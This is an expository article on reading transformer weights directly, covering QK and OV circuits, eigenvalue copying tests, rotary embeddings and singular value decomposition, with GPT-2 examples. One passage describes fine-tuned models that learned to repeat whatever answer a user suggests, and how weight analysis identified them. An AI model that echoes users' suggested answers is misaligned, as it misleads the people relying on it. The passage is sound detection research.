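# Weight-Based Interpretability of Transformers and the Problem of Used and Idle Capacity

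## Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Weight-based interpretability studies a trained neural network through its stored parameters, without reference to what the network does on particular inputs. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms a network has learned, part by part. Most researchers in the field run the network on chosen text and record what happens inside. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) contrasts that practice with working from the weights alone, a task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

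Transformers are the design behind today's large language models. A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Researchers have analyzed the internals of GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, more often than those of almost any other model. It is far behind current models but has the same main parts. The default settings in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation give its dimensions: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, texts of up to 1,024 tokens, 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, and a width of 768, which is the length of the vector that the model keeps for each token.

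### One token through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ring to". The correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The example has 14 tokens, and the one to follow is the last, "to", because the model predicts the next word at that position.

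The model first looks up the column for "to" in the embedding matrix W_E, which has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It then adds the column for the token's position from a second matrix, W_P, which has one column for each position a token can occupy.

The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and writes by adding another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

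Each layer has two stages, attention and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only place where information moves from one token position to another. A layer's 12 heads work in parallel, and each has four matrices of its own. W_Q, W_K and W_V have 64 rows and 768 columns, while W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns. The 64 is the head dimension, 768 divided by 12. For the token "to", at position i, a head does the following:

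1. It computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i from the residual stream at "to", and a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j at every position j up to and including i. Each of these is a vector of 64 numbers.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and passes the 14 results through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive numbers A_ij with a sum of one. These numbers are the attention pattern.
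3. It averages the values in those proportions: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. It multiplies r_i by W_O and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream at "to".

Wang and colleagues found that three heads near the end of the model, which they call Name Mover Heads, are decisive for its prediction in these sentences. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and their output raises the score of whichever name they attend to.

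In the usual description of a transformer, each layer stacks the result vectors of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same output. This is why it makes sense to study a head as a unit.

The MLP stage treats each position separately. An input matrix turns the vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 numbers, one per neuron. A nonlinear function, GELU, then pushes negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, and an output matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. GELU's nonlinearity is a serious obstacle to weight analysis. With the attention pattern held fixed, Elhage and colleagues could multiply matrices straight through an attention head, but they could not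 do this through an MLP, so they confined most of their paper to models without MLPs.

The model normalises the vector it reads before each stage and again before the output. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that an analyst can fold every step except the division into the neighbouring matrices beforehand, because those steps are fixed operations. The divisor depends on the vector, so an analysis of the weights alone must either ignore it or treat it as an unknown scaling factor.

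After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector at "to" into 50,257 scores, called logits, and another softmax turns those into probabilities. In GPT-2, W_U is the transpose of the embedding matrix, so the model stores only one matrix for both.

| Symbol | What it is | Shape in GPT-2 small | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | Token embedding | 768 × 50,257 | Weights |
| W_P | Position embedding | 768 × 1,024 | Weights |
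| x_i | Residual stream at position i | 768 | Activation |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | Query, key and value matrices of a head | 64 × 768 | Weights |
| q_i, k_i, v_i, r_i | Query, key, value and result vectors | 64 | Activations |
| A | Attention pattern of a head on n tokens | n × n | Activation |
| W_O | Output matrix of a head | 768 × 64 | Weights |
| W_in, W_out | Input and output matrices of an MLP | 3,072 × 768 and 768 × 3,072 | Weights |
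| W_U | Unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | Weights |

All vectors are columns, so matrices act from the left, and a superscript T marks a transpose. The product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K determines how strongly one position attends to another, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what a head writes when it attends to a position. Both are 768 × 768. Conventions vary between papers, so formulas often need transposing before they match. Wang and colleagues store the query and key matrices as the transposes of those used here. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use row vectors and write W_VO. The formulas here omit GPT-2's bias terms; Elhage and colleagues note that one can absorb them into the weights by adding a coordinate that always equals one. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

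### Weights and activations

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training. They stay the same for every input. One head of GPT-2 small has 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 weights, and the whole model has about 124 million. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. The attention pattern consists of activations, although many authors call its entries "attention weights". Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" in the example changes the residual stream, the queries and the logits, but not the weights.

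Analysing a model without running it means doing arithmetic on its weights, with no input text. The simplest case is a toy model that Elhage and colleagues call a zero-layer transformer, which embeds a token and then directly unembeds it. Its entire behaviour is given by the product W_U W_E, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "Obama" and column "Barack" is the score for "Obama" as the word after "Barack". No such table exists for a model with 12 layers, because the attention patterns and the effect of the GELUs depend on the input. Analysts of real models instead study the parts of the computation between these input-dependent steps.

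In practice, some analyses of weights also involve running part of the model. To check that their Name Mover Heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream for a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_OV, applied the final normalisation and W_U, and measured how often the same name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test doesn't use the head's attention pattern, but it does require running the model through the first MLP to get the input vectors. Elhelo and Geva start from the embedding matrix instead, so they don't need to run any of the model.

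### Directions, subspaces and rank

A vector of 768 numbers is an arrow in 768-dimensional space. Its direction is where it points, regardless of its length. The dot product of a vector with an arrow of length one measures how much of that arrow's direction the vector contains. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. One direction gives a line, two independent directions give a plane, and 64 independent directions give a 64-dimensional subspace.

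The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A matrix of rank one always outputs a multiple of the same vector, scaled by the input's component along one particular direction. W_OV has 589,824 entries, but its rank cannot exceed 64 because its output is computed from a value vector of 64 numbers. The head therefore takes what it moves from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Any part of the residual stream at right angles to that subspace does not affect what the head writes, though it may still affect where the head attends. Two heads can also write into subspaces that do not overlap, so that neither interferes with the other's output.

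The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no more special than any other directions in it. Normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Analysts therefore look for meaningful directions and pay little attention to individual coordinates.

The directions researchers hope to find correspond to features, which are properties of the input such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. A common working assumption is that an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. There may be more features than dimensions to hold them, since the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small communicate through a stream of only 768 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can learn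 to represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely present, and named this superposition. The features then interfere with one another, because their directions can't all be at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, reading along either of the other directions gives minus half its strength, and setting negative values to zero removes this error completely. When all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, so no method of reading can distinguish the result from an input with no features.

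### Capacity, used and idle

A weight matrix determines an output for every possible input vector, but the texts that a model processes produce only some of those vectors. Name copying shows how this can matter for an attention head. Elhelo and Geva searched the weights of GPT-2 small for heads that promote or suppress a name in the output when they receive that name as input. In their main experiments, a head counts as carrying out an operation if it gets at least 15% of the test pairs right, a threshold they chose after comparing with randomly initialised heads. They found the name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified, along with 25 other heads with similar operations that earlier analyses had missed.

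Elhelo and Geva suggest, plausibly, that the extra heads may be used in related tasks. But a head may also be able to copy names without any input ever making it do so, for instance because it never attends to a name. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Evidence*, a web guide to kinds of evidence in the field, describes a head whose W_OV has the right structure for moving names but which never receives the inputs that would activate it. The central problem is whether we can distinguish this head from a working name mover by the weights alone.

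Capacity here means what a set of weights could compute on some possible input. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity in work on superposition, including the ratio of features to dimensions and the range of functions that a network of a given width can compute, but none quite matches this definition. Used capacity is the part that changes the model's outputs on a stated distribution of inputs, and idle capacity is the part that has little or no effect on the outputs on that distribution.

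Whether part of a model is in use depends on the distribution of inputs, which specifies which texts appear and how often. The texts might be English web pages, Python code, or sentences about Mary and John. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, apply the same idea to single weights. They run a model twice over the same text, once unchanged and once with a single weight set to zero, and compare the next-token predictions at every position. The weight matters on the inputs where the predictions differ. In a small transformer trained on simple stories, the effect of one weight clustered around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice", where the text reports speech. That weight is in use on stories with dialogue, but with the same value it would presumably be idle on a collection of recipes.

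"Nearly so" also needs a numerical definition. In the four models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, removing a single weight changed the cross-entropy (the average penalty for poor predictions) by amounts ranging from less than 10^-6 to more than 10^-3. They could not distinguish effects smaller than 10^-6 from measurement noise.

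## Reading an attention head from its weights: the QK and OV circuits

The four weight matrices of an attention head affect the rest of the model only in pairs, W_Q with W_K and W_V with W_O. Elhage and colleagues rewrote attention so that each pair becomes a single matrix, and most later work on attention-head weights starts from these two matrices.

### Two products from four matrices

The score s_ij is the number that enters the softmax for positions i and j. Writing out the query and key in terms of the residual stream gives, for GPT-2 small,

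s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) / 8 = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j / 8 = x_i^T W_QK x_j / 8.

The query and key vectors have dropped out. Only the matrix W_QK and the residual stream at the two positions remain. The same step works for the output. Averaging the value vectors and multiplying by W_O are both linear operations, so their order makes no difference:

W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

The head applies the same matrix W_OV to the vector at every position and adds up the results, weighted by attention. If two positions attend equally to "Mary", they receive the same contribution from it.

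Each column of W_QK is a linear combination of the 64 columns of W_Q^T, so W_QK, like W_OV, has rank at most 64. At the attending position, a subspace of at least 704 of the 768 dimensions therefore has no effect on the score. The same is true at the attended position, though the two subspaces can differ.

W_OV turns one residual stream vector into another, while W_QK takes two vectors and returns a number. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) therefore analyses W_OV through its eigenvectors, which are the vectors it only rescales, and W_QK through singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one parts.

 

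Running a model from the multiplied-out matrices would be slow on ordinary hardware. W_QK has 589,824 entries, six times as many as W_Q and W_K combined (49,152 each). Elhage and colleagues call the multiplied-out form "horribly inefficient" to run. *A Digital SRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory Macro for Weight-Stationary Dynamic Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes a chip design that still uses W_QK, because storing it in advance avoids multiplying two matrices that both change with the input.

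### Tables between tokens

The entries of W_QK and W_OV refer to coordinates of the residual stream, which mean nothing individually. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices turns them into statements about tokens. For a head that reads token embeddings directly, the two tables are

QK table = W_E^T W_QK W_E, and OV table = W_U W_OV W_E.

Each entry of the QK table is the score, before scaling, between an attending token (the row) and an attended token (the column). Each column of the OV table lists how much full attention to one token adds to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but it is the product of two thin matrices with about 3.2 million entries apiece, so an analyst can store those instead.

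Ignoring position effects and normalisation, these tables and the direct product W_U W_E describe the whole of a one-layer transformer without MLPs. Elhage and colleagues read the tables as rules relating an earlier token, the current token and the next token. One head might raise the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". But each table relates only two of the three tokens, so the same head must also raise the logits for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables of their small models.

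Entries in different rows of the QK table are not directly comparable. Adding a constant to every entry in a row leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Suppose a model has a three-token vocabulary and a residual stream of width three. Let W_E and W_U both be the identity matrix, so that token 1 is the vector (1, 0, 0), and let W_OV be the diagonal matrix diag(2, 2, 0). The OV table is then W_OV itself. Full attention to token 1 adds 2 to the logit of token 1, which multiplies its odds against either other token by about 7.4. The head copies token 2 in the same way, but attention to token 3 adds nothing. If the head splits its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over tokens 1, 2 and 3, it adds 1.0, 0.6 and 0 to their logits.

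W_OV does not determine those proportions. If every row of W_QK were (0, 0, 10), the head would attend almost entirely to token 3 whenever the text contained it, and would then write almost nothing.

This separation causes problems in practice. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three pairs of models fine-tuned from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. One model in each pair had learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude computed how strongly each head's OV circuit copied answer labels such as "A" or "3", and picked the right model in all six attempts. The heads it named put about 0.08 of their attention on the suggestion, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in the honest models, but this fell short of the margin of 0.10 that Kundu had set beforehand. When Claude could also inspect attention patterns, it named heads in earlier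 layers, and those heads met the margin. An attention test cannot refute a claim about copying, and Kundu did not ablate the heads, so their role is still unknown.

### A test for copying

Nobody can inspect 2.5 billion entries for each head, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to indicate copying. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When M is the OV table and λ is positive, v is a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits. For example, v might contrast singular with plural words, so that attending to a plural word favours other plural words.

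A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with their reading of the tables. The calculation takes little compute because W_U W_O W_V W_E has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

The three-token head has eigenvalues 2, 2 and 0, and passes. So does a head with this matrix, still with identity embeddings:

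| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 | Attend to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit 1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| Change in logit 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Change in logit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0, yet attention to token 1 lowers the logit of token 1 and raises that of token 2. This can happen because the eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. The two with positive eigenvalues, (1, −1, 0) and (5, −2, 0), are only about 23 degrees apart, and each combines tokens 1 and 2.

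Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries (5 in this case), so positive eigenvalues show that a head copies on average, but not that it copies every token. One can instead inspect the diagonal, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, but these checks can miss heads that copy a property such as gender, number or tense instead of the exact word. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the eigenvalue test as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

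### Why the separate matrices have no fixed meaning

It may seem natural to inspect W_Q and W_K separately, for example to ask which features a head's queries contain. But many different pairs of matrices give exactly the same head. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix B, and replace W_Q with B W_Q and W_K with B^-T W_K, where B^-T is the transpose of the inverse of B. The new product is

(B W_Q)^T (B^-T W_K) = W_Q^T B^T B^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

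Replacing W_Q with B W_Q and W_K with B^-T W_K, for any invertible matrix B, leaves every attention score unchanged on every input. If B is ten times the identity, all the queries become ten times longer and all the keys ten times shorter. Other choices of B mix the 64 query coordinates in any invertible way. If the head has a query bias, B must multiply that too. B has 4,096 entries, so many different pairs of query and key matrices give the same scores. The value and output matrices have just as much freedom, because C W_V and W_O C^-1 give the same W_OV for any invertible C.

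A large entry or singular value of W_Q therefore depends on which of many equivalent descriptions of the head is used. The QK and OV products do not depend on that choice, and neither do the subspaces of the residual stream that the head reads from and writes to. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses these subspaces to compare heads without regard to the size of their weights.

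*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits W_Q and W_K separately into rank-one parts, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. It explains attention by studying pairs of parts, one from each matrix. In a four-layer language model, one query part responds to certain copula verbs (forms of "to be" and similar verbs). Paired with a particular key part, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Parts like these typically span several heads, so the QK product of one head can describe that head exactly and still cover only a piece of the computation.

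### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream before the first layer. Many newer models, including the Llama family, use rotary position embeddings instead, which act inside each head. They divide the 64 query and key coordinates into 32 pairs and treat each pair as a plane. At position i, the model rotates each plane by i times a fixed angle, and the angle differs from plane to plane. If R_i is the combined rotation, the score before scaling becomes

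(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j.

The matrix between the two stream vectors now depends on the distance between their positions. Over a text of 1,024 tokens, a head therefore has 1,024 QK matrices, one for each distance, all made from the same W_Q and W_K.

Reading only the matrix for distance zero can mislead. Suppose a head has a single plane that turns 90 degrees per position, and W_Q and W_K are equal. The score between two copies of a token is then positive at distance 0, zero at distance 1, negative at distance 2 and positive again at distance 4. Someone who looked only at the distance-zero matrix would conclude that the head attends to repeated tokens at any distance.

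Rotary embeddings also remove most of the freedom in choosing W_Q and W_K. The substitution with B gives W_Q^T B^T R_(j−i) B^-T W_K, which matches the original at every distance only if B^T commutes with all the rotations. When the planes turn at different speeds, B can only rotate and rescale within each plane, which leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The planes become meaningful units, though directions within a plane still do not. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom because the rotations do not affect them.

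### A model that finds the largest number

If a model is small enough, an analyst can read both tables in full and check the reading with a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The residual stream and the head both had width 32. The 151 models, each trained from a different random seed, averaged 99.92% accuracy.

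The QK table has one dominant mode, with a strength of about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the second. On the query side, the dominant mode is nearly constant across the 64 numbers, so the number at the attending position hardly affects where the head attends. On the key side, it increases with the number. Each step up adds about 1.24 to the scaled score, which multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If a sequence contains 63 and 60, the head gives 63 about 40 times as much attention as 60.

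The OV table shows that the head copies, since attending to a number raises that number's own logit the most in almost every case. The exceptions are numbers below about 7, and they matter only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Position has almost no influence. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the QK circuit to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%.

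They then used this reading to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. Wherever the reading leaves something unexplained, the proof assumes the worst case. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these four:

| Proof | Main idea | Average proven accuracy | Approximate operations |
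|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | Treat the QK, OV and direct paths separately | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | Group small numbers and assume the worst among them | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Low-rank QK | Also replace the QK table with a low-rank approximation and bound the error | 67.5% | 2^22 |

Brute force has to check 64^4 sequences, about 16.8 million. The cubic proof checks fewer cases by using a property of the softmax. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The sub-cubic proofs reduce the work further by using the pattern found in the QK table, where attention increases with the attended number regardless of the query.

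The bounds fall because the reading is only approximately true. When a proof used a rank-one approximation of the QK table, the bound was tighter for models whose table was closer to rank one. Approximating W_E, W_Q and W_K separately worked much worse, because Gross and colleagues then had to assume that the small errors combined in the most harmful way, which made the guarantee worthless. They also could not find a bound for the OV table that used little compute and avoided multiplying the table out, even though they could describe what it does in one word.

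The accuracy in these proofs is an average over all possible sequences, each weighted equally. This is feasible when every sequence can be listed, as with four numbers below 64, but no such list exists for the texts a language model might process.

### The first layer of GPT-2

In real language models, normalisation divides each vector by its spread, σ, so a score in the first layer contains the factor 1/(σ_i σ_j). Because σ_i is the same for every attended position, it sharpens or flattens the attention pattern without changing the order of the scores, but σ_j can change the order. In the first layer, each vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Both are weights, so an analyst can compute the divisors, and hence the scores, without running the model.

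Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, to learn how the model reassembles words that its tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". They substituted the two embeddings into the score and expanded it into six terms. The key bias drops out because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. The query bias remains and produces the last two terms.

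| Term in the score | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Current token with earlier token | Some heads favour tokens that together form a word or name |
| Current position with earlier position | A wave-like pattern that favours nearby positions |
| Current position with earlier token | Small contribution |
| Current token with earlier position | Small contribution |
| Query bias with earlier token | A preference linked to how common the token is |
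| Query bias with earlier position | A steady rise towards recent positions |

When the current token is "iens", the token term in head 0.7 ranks " sap" first among all 50,257 tokens and "Al" second, matching the words "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues tested how well these rankings match the frequency of token pairs in a large collection of web text. On their score, where 0.5 is chance, head 0.7 reached 0.88, the highest in the layer, and head 0.1 reached 0.40. Head 0.1's table has a strong diagonal, which means that it gives high scores to tokens identical to the current one. This agrees with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the model and classed 0.1 as a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token.

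The weight analysis also largely matched actual attention patterns. At position 500, the two purely positional terms predicted a preference for the nearest tokens, and head 0.7 showed this preference on real text. These terms did not predict head 0.1's attention well, because its token term outweighs them.

Including the normalisation divisor shows that the first token can attract a lot of attention, unless nearby tokens score higher. The embedding of the first position has an unusually large spread, so its divisor is large. The token's score before normalisation is negative, and dividing it by a large number brings it close to zero, which is high compared with the other scores.

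*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) splits first-layer attention in a similar way. Heads that spread their attention over many positions produce a stable summary of the surrounding text, which lets one search without a large corpus for neurons that respond to context. Both analyses depend on position embeddings that the model adds to the residual stream, so neither applies directly to rotary models.

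A QK reading also covers only half of what a head does. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) copied activations from one run into another to study how a language model reassembles words. On the inputs tested, the effect of attention in layer 1 came almost entirely from the value vectors, which carry the content that the heads move. Swapping the queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little.

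### Heads in deeper layers

From the second layer on, a head no longer reads token embeddings alone. In GPT-2 small, the stream entering layer 9 is the sum of the original embedding, the outputs of 108 earlier heads and the outputs of nine MLPs, leaving biases aside. With 118 terms at each position, a score in layer 9 expands into 13,924 products. W_QK is still exact, but the QK table between tokens describes only the one product that pairs an embedding with an embedding. The others involve the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. An analyst can trace some of the heads' contributions by multiplying more matrices together (composition analysis), but the MLPs are nonlinear, which prevents an exact calculation. The layer-norm divisors also depend on the outputs of all earlier layers.

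Some structure is still visible. In another experiment, Kundu trained three character-level transformers, each with four layers of six heads, and removed the embedding and unembedding before giving the weights to Claude. Claude could compute with the matrices but could not run the networks. It analysed the QK and OV products and how earlier heads feed later ones, and in all 15 attempts it named the head that most strongly continued repeated sequences when Kundu ran the full model. In the model trained on Python code, it never found the strongest head for attending to the previous character, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. Without the embedding, the products can no longer be matched to particular characters, and when asked for the training language, Claude answered "English" every time, though only one of the three models had learned from English.

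To find out what a deep head responds to, researchers usually replace the token embeddings with directions found from data. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to find small subspaces in which queries and keys match, such as one for a word's semantic category. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factors the weights of GPT-2 small into simpler units and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of them. Each pair's term is a coefficient fixed by the weights, multiplied by both units' activations on the given text, so even a pair with a large coefficient contributes nothing when either unit is inactive.

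## Splitting weight matrices into directions with singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a head's W_OV matrix as a sum of at most 64 parts. Each part reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another, and a single number gives its strength. Researchers use such parts to look for separate functions inside a head or an MLP, including in deeper layers, where a token-to-token table covers only a small part of the input.

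For any matrix W, the decomposition is

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + σ_r u_r v_r^T,

where r is the rank of W. Each term is a mode. The input directions v_i have length one and lie at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the output directions u_i. The singular values σ_i are positive and run from largest to smallest. Given an input x, a mode takes the dot product of v_i with x, multiplies it by σ_i, and outputs that multiple of u_i.

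The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has these two modes:

| | Input direction v | Output direction u | Strength σ | Rows of σ u v^T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 3)/√10 | √45 ≈ 6.71 | (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) |
| Mode 2 | (1, −1)/√2 | (3, −1)/√10 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

The two matrices in the last column sum to W. The input (1, 1) lies along v_1, so it activates only the first mode, and the output is (3, 9). The input (1, −1) activates only the second mode and gives (3, −1). Every other input is a weighted sum of these two, and its output is the sum of their outputs with the same weights.

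### What the strongest modes preserve

Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that the sum of the k strongest modes is the closest matrix to W among all matrices of rank k or less, with error measured as the sum of squared differences between entries. This error equals the sum of the squared singular values left out. In the example, keeping only the first mode leaves an error of 5, compared with a total of 50 for the squared entries of W. Setting the first row of W to zero also produces a rank-one matrix, but its error is 9.

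The theorem guarantees little about how truncating the matrix affects the model. The truncated matrix minimises the average squared error in the output if the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, but the inputs to a real layer are not. If every input lay along (1, −1), the layer would use only the weak mode, and the strong mode would be idle capacity. The rank-one approximation would then output zero every time, even though it preserves 90% of W by the theorem's measure. Even a small error on real inputs may greatly affect later layers, while a large one may have no effect.

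Some evidence suggests that weak modes matter in language models. Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of a random matrix, so departures from the prediction suggest learning. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared this prediction with weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B and found departures among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. It also reports that the singular vectors in these regions overlap considerably with the main directions of the activations. Discarding weak modes as noise may therefore remove directions that real inputs use. Measures of effective rank, which summarise how many modes carry a matrix's strength, may also overlook these directions.

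### Turning a singular vector into a list of words

The usual way of reading modes comes from Beren Millidge and Sid Black (2022), who decomposed the weights of several GPT-2 models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a matrix: W_OV for an attention head, W_in or W_out for an MLP.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Keep the singular vectors that have the same length as the residual stream. These are both u_i and v_i for W_OV, v_i for W_in, and u_i for W_out. The other vectors of an MLP matrix are patterns over neurons.
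4. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
5. Read the tokens with the highest scores and look for a common theme.

The lowest scores are also worth reading, because reversing the signs of u_i and v_i together leaves the mode unchanged, so which end counts as positive is arbitrary. The embedding matrix is the natural choice for scoring input directions, and in GPT-2 it gives the same scores as the unembedding matrix.

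The result depends on which matrix is decomposed. The singular vectors of W_O alone depend on the arbitrary choice of value coordinates. Those of W_OV change if one first multiplies the layer norm's learned scale into the matrix, because stretching some coordinates changes which directions are at right angles.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, Millidge and Black found many lists with an obvious theme. Different modes of head 22.10 gave lists of words for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The modes of head 22.3 covered unrelated topics, and fire and ice appeared at opposite ends of the same direction. Other heads produced mostly punctuation or lists with no visible theme. Random matrices gave no themes, so the method does not create them by itself. MLP matrices also had many readable modes, but QK matrices had few. Millidge and Black suggested that attention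 patterns depend more on syntax than on meaning.

They then labelled 960 modes of W_in by hand, 40 from each layer, which took about six hours. A mode counted as readable if roughly 70–80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme. The share of readable modes rose with layer depth. Within a layer, the first mode was rarely readable, the next ones usually were, and modes further down the list were readable less often.

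To cover more modes, Millidge and Black prompted GPT-3 to name a theme for each of the first 30 modes of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and used a second prompt to check its answers. The readable share rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. It did not fall over the first 30 modes as it had with their own labels, which they called a major inconsistency. They had no correct answers to compare against, and GPT-3 tended to invent themes, which the second prompt only partly corrected. The percentages therefore measure how often a reader can find a theme in a short list of words, and a different kind of test is needed to find out whether the theme describes what the mode does.

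### Testing the labels

Subtracting σ_i u_i v_i^T from the matrix removes mode i. Millidge and Black removed the fire mode of head 22.3 and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The word's log-probability fell much more than when they removed other modes of the same head, and it rose when they removed the mode for ice. This supports both labels. But removing one mode rarely changed what the model wrote, which they attributed to similar processing in many other layers.

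Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply the idea to MLP weights throughout the GPT-2 family in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, an ICML paper. They call each mode a detector-effector unit. In W_out, for instance, v_i would detect a pattern of neuron activations, and u_i would be the direction the MLP then writes. If a is the vector of neuron activations and w_t is the row of W_U for token t, the mode adds σ_i (v_i · a)(w_t · u_i) to that token's logit, ignoring normalisation.

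Xue and Andrzejak measure the direct causal contribution of individual modes to predictions and use these contributions to find the dominant pathways. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find features. A measured contribution shows that a mode matters for a prediction, but not whether a description of the mode is correct. For example, a mode with a large effect on the logit of "Paris" could respond to France, to capital cities or to any capitalised word.

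Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, tested labels in several ways on CLIP, a model whose image and text networks give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. An analyst can therefore compare a mode of the image network with the vectors of whole phrases, without running the network on any images. Gentile and colleagues decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of a 24-layer image transformer, with 16 heads per layer and 64 modes per head, for a total of 4,096 modes.

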